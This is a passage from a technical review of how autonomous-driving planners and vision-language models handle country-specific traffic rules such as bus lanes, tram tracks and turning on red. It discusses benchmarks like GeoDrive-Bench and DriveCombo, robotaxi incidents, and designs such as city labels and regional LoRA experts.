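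Suppose an automated car pulls across the tracks 45 metres ahead of the tram and gets stuck behind other traffic. If the tram driver takes one second to react, the tram travels 14 metres before it begins to brake and needs 48 metres in total to stop, so it hits the car. A car in the tram's place would have stopped with 19 metres to spare. A predictor trained mainly on cars could easily forecast that the tram will stop in time.

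A tram's path is easier to forecast than a car's because the rails fix it. If the map contains the tracks, the predictor only has to forecast the tram's speed. Otherwise, it may predict that the tram will follow a bend in the car lane or steer around a parked van. The planner also has to allow for the ends of a long tram, which can swing into the next lane on a tight curve.

### What the maps leave out

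The table compares three widely used driving datasets with MapDR, which Chang and colleagues built specifically to connect signs with lanes.

| Dataset | Bus lanes on the map | Hours | Tram tracks | Are buses labelled separately from cars? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuPlan | No layer for them | No | No | No, but their size is recorded |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | No | No | No | No, but their size is recorded |
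| Argoverse 2 | Yes, as a type of lane | No | No | Yes |
| MapDR | Yes | Yes | No | It does not track other vehicles |

Waymo's map lists lane centres, lane and road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs and driveway entrances. It has a lane type for bicycles but none for buses. The labels for moving objects distinguish only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, although some of Waymo's camera labels separate buses from cars. Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, marks whether a lane is for vehicles, bicycles or buses, but a model trained on it cannot learn when the restriction applies.

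Software for real cars can also lack a lane type for buses. Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. sakurapuare's *Proto Schema*, an unofficial guide to Apollo's map format, lists lane types for cycling, parking and the hard shoulder, but not for buses.

A model that relies on such a map cannot distinguish a bus lane from an ordinary one, just as the Tartu planners could not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. It might use an indirect clue, such as a line of buses, but that clue disappears when the lane is empty, which is when a car would gain most from using it.

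Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for this argument in *TrafficSignBench*. They placed signs on real Moscow road layouts in a simulator and tested planners in closed loop. One group of eight scenario types covers detours, blocked roads, and lanes reserved for buses or bicycles. A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

Planners that received no information about the signs succeeded in 0.7% to 3.7% of the runs in this group. The researchers then added the signs to the input of one planner, PlanT-2, and trained it further on examples of compliant driving, which raised its success rate from 0.7% to 90.8%. To check that the signs caused the improvement, they hid the sign's meaning from the retrained planner in a smaller set of scenes but left the plate in place as an unnamed object. Its success rate in those scenes fell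 from 83.8% to 5.6%.

The experiment shows that a planner can learn a reserved-lane rule once its input contains the restriction, but Smirnova and colleagues give no separate result for bus lanes. They also excluded signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and the planner received each sign in digital form rather than having to read it from an image. A lane closed to private cars at rush hour is therefore harder than anything in this test.

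*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a German dataset with maps in a richer format, the open format Lanelet2, that link every sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs. The dataset's labels cover 220 kinds of German sign, 120 of which occur in the data. But *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that Lanelet2 does not represent all the traffic rules for a scene. For example, it has no information about driving against a lane's intended direction, which a car may need to do when overtaking.

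### Fines in China and cars on tram tracks

Tesla had trouble with bus lanes before it launched its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in China. *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk, the company's chief executive, called bus lanes "one of our biggest challenges" on an investor call in January 2025. He said that cars may use the lanes only at certain hours and that drivers who enter at other times get an automatic ticket.

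Tesla also had trouble getting suitable recordings. According to Musk, China did not allow the company to take its training video abroad, and the US government did not allow it to train in China. Tesla therefore used videos of Chinese streets from the internet. These may teach a model what Chinese roads look like, but they are a poor source for bus lane rules because they rarely come with a reliable time of day or the legal status of the vehicle that filmed them.

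Fines followed soon after the launch in February 2025, but the best-documented ones were not for bus lane violations. Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media* describes car blogger Chen Zhen's footage of a test drive that led to seven fines, for violations that included driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight from turning lanes. Electrek also reports seven tickets from one drive and concludes that the system did not understand local traffic rules.

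These accounts come from drivers' online posts, and they do not show how often the system made such mistakes. They suggest that reserved lanes caused trouble even without a timetable, since China's restriction on driving in bicycle lanes does not usually depend on rush hour.

Light-rail incidents in the United States are more dangerous but less useful for understanding local rules. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* describes a Waymo robotaxi that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix on 7 January 2026 and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody reported a collision or an injury.

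An outdated map is one possible reason a Waymo car drove on light rail tracks. Boston 25 News' *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* notes that the city had added the line within the past year and that the area was under construction. It also says that Waymo updates its cars' routes and systems weekly, so the line's age doesn't prove that the map was outdated. Waymo had not explained the incident when SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* appeared.

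In November 2026, another Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks near a station in San Diego. AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems* cites a witness who said the trolley operator braked before the crossing. The car then reversed through a lowered gate and bent it. The transit agency said it was investigating. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials called for more control over how such cars operate.

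Neither the San Diego incident nor the Phoenix one is good evidence that a model fails when it moves to a place with different tram laws. Practically every country requires drivers to keep off railway tracks when a train is coming, so the San Diego car broke a general rule. Phoenix is one of the cities where Waymo has driven longest.

### Map the lane, read the sign or stay out

Adding permissions and hours to the map is the most precise remedy for bus lanes. A program can compare them with the clock, the calendar and the car's legal class, determine whether the lane is open, and pass the result to the planner. The planner then needs to learn only how to respond to a closed lane, so the same planner can work in cities with different timetables. The weakness is that the map must be kept up to date. Chang and colleagues note that conventional detailed maps cannot keep up with rapid changes,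 and a wrong hour on the map could get the whole fleet fined on the same morning.

A car that reads signs itself doesn't have to wait for a new map, but the published error rates are high. In the supplement to *Driving by the Rules* (2025), a system built for the task extracted 72.0% of the rules on bus lane signs without any errors. In a separate test, it found 76.8% of the correct links between these rules and lanes. If the errors in the two steps are independent, it would get both right about 55% of the time.

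Luo and colleagues improved the matching by training a vision-language model to explain its answer. A larger model first wrote an explanation of which lane each sign governs, then revised it after being given the correct answer. They kept only the 4,517 of 11,060 examples where another model could derive the answer from the explanation. They trained their model on these by trial and error, with half the reward for reading the rule and half for choosing the right lanes. Across all types of sign, the combined score for both tasks rose from 0.642 to 0.723, where 1 is perfect. This is still too low for a car to rely on sign reading alone, but the car could use the result to flag places where the map may be out of date.

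A car that follows a simpler rule, to stay out of bus lanes altogether, needs much less information. It has to recognise the lane, perhaps from large letters on the road, but does not need to know the hours or the permitted users. However, the rule causes delay. With the Chinese timetable, it keeps the car out of a lane that it could legally use for 148 hours a week. The rule also needs exceptions, because many cities let or require drivers to enter the bus lane just before turning towards the kerb.

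In a new city, a self-driving car should stay out of tram and bus lanes by default, and the company can let it use individual lanes after checking their hours. The company must also find out whether the law treats its robotaxis as taxis. If so, they may be allowed in lanes that private cars must avoid, and training them on recordings of private drivers would make them too cautious about using those lanes.

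A planner can rely on keeping off the tracks only where trams have their own roadway. Where cars and trams share a street, the map should include the tracks, and the predictor should treat a tram as a separate kind of vehicle with a fixed path and long braking distances. The planner can then take the same precaution in any country by entering the tracks only if it can clear them without making a tram slow down. It still needs the local rule for a tram stopped with its doors open, because driving slowly past one is legal in Leipzig but illegal in Melbourne.

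## Can a model tell from the scene which country's rules apply?

A model can often identify the country in a picture but still apply another country's rule. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that means "give way" in most other countries. A model may recognise Japan from the writing on the signs and still answer that a driver only has to give way. Published tests suggest that missing knowledge of the rule causes more errors than failure to recognise the country, though most of the evidence comes from small models that answer questions rather than drive. Nobody appears to have checked whether planners or predictors can recognise the country or have learned its rules.

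A model normally has to both recognise the country and apply its rule correctly. Suppose it recognises the country in 90% of scenes and applies that country's rule correctly in 60% of those. It then gets 54% of scenes right for the right reason. Giving it the country raises this to 60%, and giving it the rule can raise it much further because the model no longer has to identify the country or recall the rule.

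### Recognising the country

How well vision-language models recognise a country depends heavily on the clues in the picture. The review *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the model GeoReasoner identifies the correct country 82.4% of the time. Its developers trained it on street views from 48 countries and kept only pictures with useful clues.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, made the task harder. They collected 500 street panoramas, each with four possible countries, and took the wrong options from neighbouring countries where they could. They also removed easy pictures, such as those with national flags or distinctive writing on shopfronts. For another 310 pictures, models had to give a more exact location, often a street. Across both tasks, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 56.3%, and the best open model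 scored 34.7%. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on the country questions by up to 2.5%, and access to web search lowered GPT-4o's by 13.2%.

These scores probably understate what a model could do from a car, which passes many signs and number plates in a few minutes. Some confusions are also harmless. A model that mistakes Austria for Germany still has the correct driving side and the correct rule on priority to the right, but one that mistakes Hong Kong for mainland China gets the driving side wrong.

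### How GeoDrive-Bench hides the country

GeoDrive-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tests whether a model can both recognize which country a scene is from and apply that country's traffic rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions never name the country. The scenes come from six public driving datasets, one each for China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States.

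To find suitable scenes, the researchers listed 13 kinds of situation in which countries differ in their laws, enforcement or road layout. The list includes turning on red, bus lanes, roundabouts and buses leaving a stop. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a text description, searched the recordings for frames with the right objects, such as a traffic light and a crossing. A vision-language model with 235 billion parameters then picked the relevant frames. It had the country's name, the local rule and the expected action, so its task was much easier than that of the tested models.

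The large model also recorded the facts of each scene, such as the lanes, signals and positions of other road users. The questions use these facts, and their wrong options include actions that would be right in another country. The counterfactual check described earlier kept a question if at least one other country's rule changed the right answer.

This filter removes questions that general good driving would answer, but some of the remaining questions can still be answered without recognising the particular country. At a red light in Japan, for example, a model that mistakes the scene for Britain will also choose to wait and score a point.

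Human experts reviewed a tenth of the 5,873 questions that remained. The researchers then adjusted their instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, until it agreed with the experts 91% of the time. Claude marked 84.5% of the answers in the full set as correct, 11.0% as wrong and 4.3% as ambiguous, and human reviewers settled the borderline cases. Because Claude still disagreed with the experts 9% of the time, some wrong answers probably remain in the benchmark.

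The questions fall into four groups. Perception questions are about what the scene contains or what a sign means, prediction questions are about what other road users will do, planning questions are about what the car should do, and region questions are about a local rule that the picture may not show.

### What the models got right

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models by having them answer directly, reason in steps before answering, and answer with the relevant rule supplied. In the third case, the researchers replaced the country's name with "this country". With four options, guessing would score 25%.

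| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning in steps | With the relevant rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.5% | 47.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9% | 51.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 50.5% | 77.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.9% | 54.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | 77.2% |

Accuracy differed widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. Its Japanese score is well below the rate expected from guessing, so the model must have chosen certain wrong answers more often than chance, perhaps those that would be right elsewhere. When the model was given the relevant rule, its Japanese score rose to 82.4%. InternVL3-8B's score on the same questions rose from 17.6%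 to 95.8%.

Ma and colleagues give the triangular stop sign as an example of a cue that the models detect but do not connect with the right rule. Most of the Japanese questions concern road signs, so misinterpreting one common sign may have made many answers wrong. The Japanese perception scores may therefore be a less reliable measure of how the models handle Japanese traffic law as a whole than their size suggests.

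Five of the seven models scored lower when the prompt told them to identify the country, state the local rule and describe the scene before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on British planning questions fell from 63.1% to 35.8%. The researchers suggest that the extra steps amplify wrong assumptions about the region when a model doesn't start with the right rule.

### Is it the country or the rule that the models lack?

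Supplying the rule could have helped because the models had failed to recognise the country or because they did not know its rule. Ma and colleagues did not test the models with the country named and the rule left out, which would have separated these two explanations.

The paper's main evidence is an analysis of about 500 errors by InternVL3-8B and a retrained version of it. It sorts the errors into four types: misreading the picture, naming the wrong country, failing to apply the local rule, and faulty reasoning. Failing to apply the local rule accounted for 84% of the original model's sampled errors in Japan and 77% in India.

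One question about school warning signs shows this error clearly. InternVL3-8B recognised Japan from the writing, Britain from the street layout, India from the auto-rickshaws and China from the number plates. For all four, it answered that the sign is a yellow diamond, which is right only in Japan. This is fairly convincing evidence that recognition was not the problem on this question. For the full sample, the sorting relies on the model's written reasoning, which may differ from what determined its answer.

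Ma and colleagues also gave the models wrong rules, taken from another section of the same country's handbook. InternVL3-8B scored 61.2% on the region questions with the right rule and 39.8% with a wrong one. They conclude that the models accept any rule in the prompt without checking it against the scene.

The wrong rules did much less damage when compared with having no rule, so most of the apparent harm came from losing the right rule. When the four groups are weighted by their number of questions, InternVL3-8B scored about 57% with a wrong rule and 57.4% when reasoning without a rule. Gemma3-12B scored about one point lower with a wrong rule than without one, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored about seven points higher.

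A foreign rule on the same topic would probably mislead a model more than an unrelated one. A rule about number plates is easy to ignore at a roundabout, but a German model that receives the California rule for unmarked junctions has no obvious way to detect that it is the wrong rule. The test does not cover this mistake, which a car could easily make after crossing a border.

### Larger models with the country named

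*DriveCombo* provides separate evidence because it names the country in every question, so models don't have to recognise it. Its roughly 70,000 questions are based on the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries, with pictures from the CARLA simulator. The 14 tested models include GPT-5 pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much stronger than those tested on GeoDrive-Bench. The table gives average scores on the easiest questions, which involve a single rule.

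| Country | Six commercial models | Eight open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 86.3% | 71.4% |
| China | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| United Kingdom | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| Australia | 79.1% | 61.8% |
| Japan | 73.9% | 63.6% |

The commercial models scored 12 points lower on questions about Japan than on questions about the United States, even though they did not mistake the country. This supports the view that they have not learned some local rules or fail to apply them. However, each country has its own questions, and the Japanese ones may be harder, which could also explain the gap.

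Misreading the pictures explains only a small part of the errors. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, GPT-5 pro's score on single-rule questions rose from 86.9% to 89.2%. On questions where the model must decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority, it scored 44.2% with pictures and 47.4% with text. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of the questions.

The way the researchers made the questions weakens comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and a question stayed in only if Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 pro all accepted it. These three models were also among those tested, so the questions may have favoured them. The instructions for writing questions also contain an example that marks option B as correct but explains why option A is right.

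*DriveQA* (2025), a test based on American driving exams, likewise found that vision-language models had limited knowledge of traffic rules unless researchers trained them on the subject. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The gap between countries may also have narrowed, but these tests cannot show whether it has.

A better experiment would ask each question three ways: with the country hidden, with the country named, and with the rule supplied. The gain from naming the country would measure how much a model loses by not recognizing it, and the further gain from supplying the rule would measure how much it loses by not knowing the law. GeoDrive-Bench already has the questions and rules, so the experiment would need only one more prompt.

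### Answers without a picture

A model can score well on GeoDrive-Bench without understanding the scene. When Ma and colleagues removed the pictures, InternVL3-8B still answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.0% when the pictures were included. LLaVA-1.6-7B's score fell by less than two percentage points. A model without a picture cannot infer the country from the street, so these scores must come from the wording of the questions and from general habits. The researchers note that cautious answers, such as slowing down or giving way, are often right.

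Blurring the pictures lowered InternVL3-8B's score by only 2.1 points, although it made sign text and lane markings harder to read. Small clues such as number plates therefore seem to contribute little to its score. The model may recognise the country from the general look of the street, or it may answer many questions without recognising the country.

Some questions also have little to do with driving. One is about what number plates normally look like on private cars in the country shown. InternVL3-8B identified the United States from English signs and a 25 mph speed limit and answered that American plates are black with white or silver characters, but each state has its own design. The mistake shows poor knowledge of the country but would not make a car break the law.

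The benchmark's rules are not fully reliable. Ma and colleagues drew on Wikipedia and the traffic descriptions that Li and colleagues released with their language-model method. For India, the benchmark's list of situations bans turning left on red by default, while its handbook allows it unless a sign or signal forbids it. At least one of them must be wrong, so some questions about this turn may have the wrong answer.

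Ma and colleagues tested seven models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. They left out commercial models because outsiders cannot inspect or retrain them in the same way. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers do not directly measure how a planner would behave. A model that correctly answers that it must stop at a Japanese stop sign could still fail to detect the sign in time.

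### Can training put the rules into the model?

DriveOPD, a training method from the same researchers, is meant to teach a model local rules so that it no longer needs them in the prompt. It uses two copies of one vision-language model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the picture, the question and the country's handbook, with the country's name removed. The student receives only the picture and the question. Training changes only the student, to make its answers more like the teacher's.

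The student first writes an answer. For each word or part of a word in it, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and teacher copies give to every possible continuation. It then reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. NOMAD uses the same measure to compare two planners, and here the teacher takes the place of the original planner.

Suppose the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 90% and "give way" 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 1.15. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.04. Because the comparison follows the student's own answers, training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

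After one pass through the training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 61.0% to 77.3%. Without a rule in the prompt, both trained models did at least as well as the original models did with the relevant rule. The scores also became more even across countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 97.2% on the Japanese perception questions but 28.1% on the Japanese region questions, barely better than guessing.

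These gains do not show that the models can apply the rules to new scenes. Ma and colleagues trained and tested the models on all 5,053 questions in the benchmark, holding out no country, scene or question. They point out that the training never used the correct answers. However, the teacher had the handbook, and the original models answered 70% to 77% of these questions correctly when given the relevant rule. The student was therefore tested on questions for which it had already learned the teacher's mostly correct answers.

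Repeated questions may also explain how the student could do better than its teacher. If the same question appears with many Japanese scenes and the teacher usually answers it correctly, the student can learn to give that answer every time. The published examples reuse some questions word for word, including the one about number plates.

Because each country's pictures come from a different dataset, the student could also learn to tell the countries apart by each dataset's colours or camera angle. This shortcut would fail on a car with a different camera. Testing the student on new scenes from a second dataset in each country would show how much of the gain remains.

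*DriveCombo* used a fairer split, with 80% of its questions for training and 20% for testing. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on single-rule questions rose from 72.5% to 90.3% after training, though the final test also let the model reason in steps and look up passages in the rule books. The training set contained every individual rule, so the result shows that a model can learn the rules of countries it trains on, but not how it would perform in a new country.

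The closest test of how models handle a new country's rules used language models that were given no pictures. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes models trained on German traffic law and tested on Austrian and Irish rules without further training. The results varied, and the paper advises against using the models outside German traffic law without more validation. A language model wrote the questions, and no legal expert had checked them.

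If a model does well in a country left out of its driving training, it probably either learned that country's rules earlier from general text or was trained on driving from a country with similar rules. Researchers should therefore test the model on that country's rules before the driving training begins.

### Looking inside driving networks

A planner cannot explain in words which country it has recognised, so researchers would have to look for this information in its internal numbers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these numbers while the network itself stays unchanged. For the driving side, the probe would estimate

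P(left-hand traffic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h − b))

where h is the list of numbers inside the network, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b.

Researchers have probed driving networks for several years, but apparently not for the city, country or driving side. *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used probes to test networks trained on driving in CARLA. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) found that probes could accurately read interpretable features from predictors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed planners for the future positions of the car and its neighbours. Those planners were trained without traffic-light scenes, so they could not have learned a rule about turning on red.

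A probe could probably identify the city from the internal features of many camera-based planners. In *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models*, a linear probe on CLIP, a general image network, identified the correct city out of 56 in 85.9% of cases. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, not to drive, so finding the same information in a planner would be little evidence that the planner had learned any traffic rules.

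The input to a map-based planner includes lane directions, which already reveal the driving side. A probe of the network might therefore succeed only because the network passed those directions on. To control for this, Jeon and colleagues train a second probe on the raw input and count only the first probe's improvement over it.

A probe for "Singapore" might also succeed by detecting only a few junctions that the planner memorised during training. *Don't Test Where You Trained* compared planners on the same scenes after training them with and without drives through those places. Planners that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without the local drives, while a simple planner with no view of the street lost 1.5 points. Testing the probe on streets that were in neither its training data nor the planner's would reduce this risk.

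The mirrored Singapore scenes that Wang and colleagues built could test whether a probe detects the driving side or some other feature of Singapore. A probe trained on ordinary scenes probably detects the driving side if its output changes from "left" to "right" when the scenes are mirrored, and some other feature if it doesn't.

Even reliable information about the place may not affect how a model drives. *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* gives an example of a planner that did not use helpful information it had. A network trained by behaviour cloning drove much better when researchers used it to estimate facts about the scene, such as whether a red light applied, than when it controlled the car directly. The better version also learned from labels for those facts, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

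The earlier red-light example shows how researchers could check whether a planner uses the information it contains about local rules. If a probe of the planner's internal numbers gives a 95% probability that the place forbids turning on red, a planner that has learned both local habits should turn about 6% of the time. If it still turns 72% of the time, it contains the information but does not use it for this decision.

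Changing a model's internal numbers gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information they encode. Jeon and colleagues altered a network's internal forecast of a nearby car and checked whether the network's plan changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for a planner trained by behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a predictor. They read the new plans with another probe and did not test them by driving, so the effect on actual driving is less certain.

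The same method could test whether a planner has learned local rules. Taş and Wagner took the difference between a predictor's internal states for opposite features and added it to the network, which changed the forecasts while keeping them physically possible. Researchers could take the same kind of difference between scenes from San Francisco and New York City. If adding the "New York" direction made a planner wait at red lights but didn't change its driving at green lights, the planner very likely links the city to a habit about turning on red. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

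A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the network might encode the location in a form that a linear classifier cannot read or in a layer that the researchers did not examine. Even a successful intervention would show only that the planner had learned a local habit, which may differ from the law. For example, a planner that copied New York's drivers could have a clear internal signal for the city and still make illegal turns as often as they do.

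## Does it help to tell the model where it is, or to train it on local driving?

Training on local driving probably helps most, and a location label adds a smaller gain. The label should matter most where two places look alike but have different rules. Developers have tried three designs: one model that takes its location as an input, separate components for each region, and one model trained further on local recordings. Most published tests measure general driving quality, so they give little evidence on whether the models obey local law.

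### A city label as an input

AnyD, the camera-based planner by Zhu and colleagues, is an early example of the first design. Its region label is a list of 11 numbers, one for each city in the training data, with a 1 for the current city and 0 for the others. Each city also has its own 512 numbers, which are learned during training and affect how the planner processes the image.

An image network first turns the picture into 512 channels. Each channel is a grid of 8 by 13 cells that records how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. An attention module combines the city's numbers with these channels and computes a weight for every channel. The adjusted channels are

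F′ = Σ αₕ (zₕ ⊗ F)

where F is the original channels, zₕ is the list of 512 weights from one of three parallel "heads", αₕ is the importance of that head, and ⊗ multiplies each channel by its weight. The planner computes its path from the adjusted channels and the car's speed.

Suppose one channel responds to the right edge of the road and another to the left. If the first had a high weight in Boston and the second in Singapore, the same planner could keep to a different side in each city. Zhu and colleagues show something similar with a single picture, where the most important head concentrates on the middle and right with the Boston label and on the left with the Singapore label.

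They attribute this shift to left-hand traffic, which is plausible. They also found that the planner relies on its heads differently in Singapore than in other cities. But Miami's pattern is unusual too, and they attribute it to tropical scenery, so an unusual pattern doesn't prove that the planner has learned a different traffic rule.

Training adds two contrastive terms, which reward the model for keeping different cases apart. The first concerns navigation commands. The planner has a separate output for turning left, going forward and turning right, and an ordinary recording trains only the output for the command the driver followed. The extra term compares all the outputs with the recorded path:

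−log [exp(−d/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ)]

Here d is the distance from the recorded path to the output for the correct command, the sum runs over the distances dₖ for all commands, and τ sets how sharply the penalty distinguishes between them. With invented distances of 1 metre for the correct output and 3 and 4 metres for the others, and τ = 1, the penalty is 0.17. If the 3-metre distance were also 1 metre, the penalty would rise to 0.72.

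The second term makes each head's importance similar for scenes from the same city and different for scenes from different cities. It therefore separates cities even when they have the same traffic law. For example, it pushes apart Palo Alto and Mountain View, which are neighbours in California, just as it does Palo Alto and Singapore.

### What the label improved

Zhu and colleagues combined recordings from Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo. Ten of the 11 cities are American, and the other, Singapore, is the only one with left-hand traffic. The table gives the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over 2.5 seconds.

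| Planner | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| No location | 1.16 m |
| City label simply added to the picture's features | 1.14 m |
| City label with the attention module | 1.09 m |
| The same, with both contrastive terms (AnyD) | 1.05 m |

The whole method therefore reduced the error by 11 centimetres, or about 9%. Some of this reduction comes from the command term, which is unrelated to location.

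The label reduced the planner's error in Singapore from 1.10 to 1.03 metres, a smaller gain than the average, though Singapore should have gained the most if the label mainly taught local law. TCP, an existing planner without a location input, reached 1.01 metres there. The planner can probably tell the driving side well enough from the pictures alone. In another version of the experiment, where each city kept its recordings on its own server and shared only the model's updates, the label reduced Singapore's error more, from 0.95 to 0.82 metres.

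Results by type of scene also suggest that the location label helped with more than traffic rules. On highways, AnyD's error was 1.37 metres, compared with 7.66 metres for the planner without location. At red lights AnyD's error was only slightly lower, at 0.60 metres compared with 0.66, and at stop signs it was slightly higher, at 0.66 metres compared with 0.63. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues divided Miami into three areas by traffic pattern, which cut the error there from 1.60 to 1.11 metres even though the law is the same throughout the city.

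Each city appears in only one of the three datasets, so the city label also identifies the camera and the car. "Phoenix", for example, always means a Waymo car. Some of the gain may therefore come from adjusting to the equipment, and that part would disappear if a company used one type of car everywhere.

The researchers also tested AnyD in closed loop in three CARLA towns. They changed one town to left-hand traffic and filled another with faster vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. AnyD achieved a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations and collisions. The older planner also processes images differently, so the label does not explain the whole difference. The score covers all three towns together, but a video in the supplement shows the older planner struggling with left-hand traffic.

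### A label for a place the model has never seen

A location label lets the model use what it learned from recordings with the same label, but it does not contain the local rule. AnyD has no label for New York City, and if its developers added one, the 512 numbers representing it would be untrained. Using Boston's label instead would make the model drive as it learned to in Boston, including turning on red.

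Coarser labels would help in some cases. A planner trained only in London could use a label for Britain in Leeds, because the two cities have nearly the same traffic law. A label for the United States would be too coarse for turning on red, where the rule varies by place. Developers could instead give the planner a separate setting for each rule, such as which side to drive on and whether turning on red is allowed by default. The planner could then drive in a new place if each of that place's settings appeared somewhere in training, although it might not handle an unfamiliar combination well.

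A planner that relies on its location label can also fail when the label is wrong. If a car drives off a ferry in Calais with its label still set to Britain, a planner that learned the driving side from the label alone would keep left, even with French signs and oncoming cars in view. Hiding the label in some training scenes should make the planner use signs and traffic as well as the label.

### A separate component for each region

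The second design gives each region its own component. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a diffusion planner, which refines random numbers step by step into a path. The modified planner keeps the original network and has five small add-ons, one shared by all regions and four "experts" for particular sites.

Each add-on uses a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the original network multiplies its input by a matrix W. The add-on changes this matrix to W + BA, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 numbers, while a rank-4 add-on has 2,048. Each add-on therefore takes little storage, and a company can replace one without changing the others, which would be useful when one country changes its law.

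The four experts belong to the university campuses in Hongo and Nagoya, the suburb of Kashiwa, and the Shalun test site. Li and colleagues tested them on three other maps in Japan's Aichi Prefecture: a research campus, a suburban district and an open park. For each planned path, they measured the largest sideways displacement from the line of its starting lane within eight seconds.

The simplest policy, always using the geographically nearest expert, gave an average displacement of 13.7 metres. None of the seven automatic selection methods tested on all three maps did better, and six were significantly worse. One of them was a classifier that recognised the four training sites perfectly, but it assigned most of the new scenes to Hongo, which gave poor paths. Even choosing the best expert for every scene would have reduced the displacement by only 0.9 metres, because all four experts did badly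 in the same places, especially the park.

This is good evidence that switching between experts doesn't help much with unfamiliar streets. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar laws, because the nearest expert was for Nagoya, which is in the same prefecture as the test maps and has the same traffic law. A German expert might do much better than a British one at an unmarked junction in Germany. Choosing an expert by law is also easier than choosing one by scene, because the car's position determines the jurisdiction.

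Distance is a poor basis for choosing an expert. Li and colleagues also tried blending the experts, with weights proportional to exp(−distance/τ). Suppose a company had one expert centred on London and another on Lille. Dover is about 108 kilometres from London and 134 from Lille, so with τ at 200 kilometres, as in their main comparison, the French expert would make up 47% of the blend driving a car in Dover. Traffic law changes all at once at a border, so any blend of this kind is wrong near one.

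### Does the Singapore result concern the driving side?

Li and colleagues also ran a test with the four cities in nuPlan, leaving one city out of training each time. They used one shared add-on instead of regional experts, trained it to imitate recorded driving in three cities, and then measured sideways displacement in all four.

| Cities used to train the add-on | Boston | Pittsburgh | Las Vegas | Singapore |
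| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original planner) | 2.17 m | 4.51 m | 1.86 m | 8.64 m |
| All but Boston | 1.63 m | 3.15 m | 1.25 m | 5.10 m |
| All but Pittsburgh | 1.71 m | 3.40 m | 1.37 m | 5.61 m |
| All but Las Vegas | 1.71 m | 3.27 m | 1.34 m | 5.44 m |
| All but Singapore | 1.71 m | 3.49 m | 1.42 m | 5.60 m |

Training on the three American cities cut the displacement in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, by 35%, from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. The add-ons whose training included Singapore scored between 5.10 and 5.61 metres there, so adding local driving to the training made little or no difference.

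This may be because only the add-on was new to Singapore. The original planner is an existing model for nuPlan, which includes Singapore, so it had probably trained on the city's streets before the experiment began. It also scored 0.858 in closed-loop tests there and stayed on the road in 97% of runs, which would be surprising for a planner that had never seen left-hand traffic.

Correct driving can also move a car sideways, so the remaining 5.60 metres cannot be treated as error. A car that correctly follows a quarter-circle with a radius of 15 metres ends up 15 metres to the side of its starting line, while one that wrongly crosses into the next lane on a straight road moves only about 3.5 metres. Interpreting the figure would require the human drivers' displacement in the same scenes. Displacement also fell by 25% to 28% in the three American cities when each was left out, so most of the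 improvement in Singapore probably has nothing to do with which side of the road people drive on.

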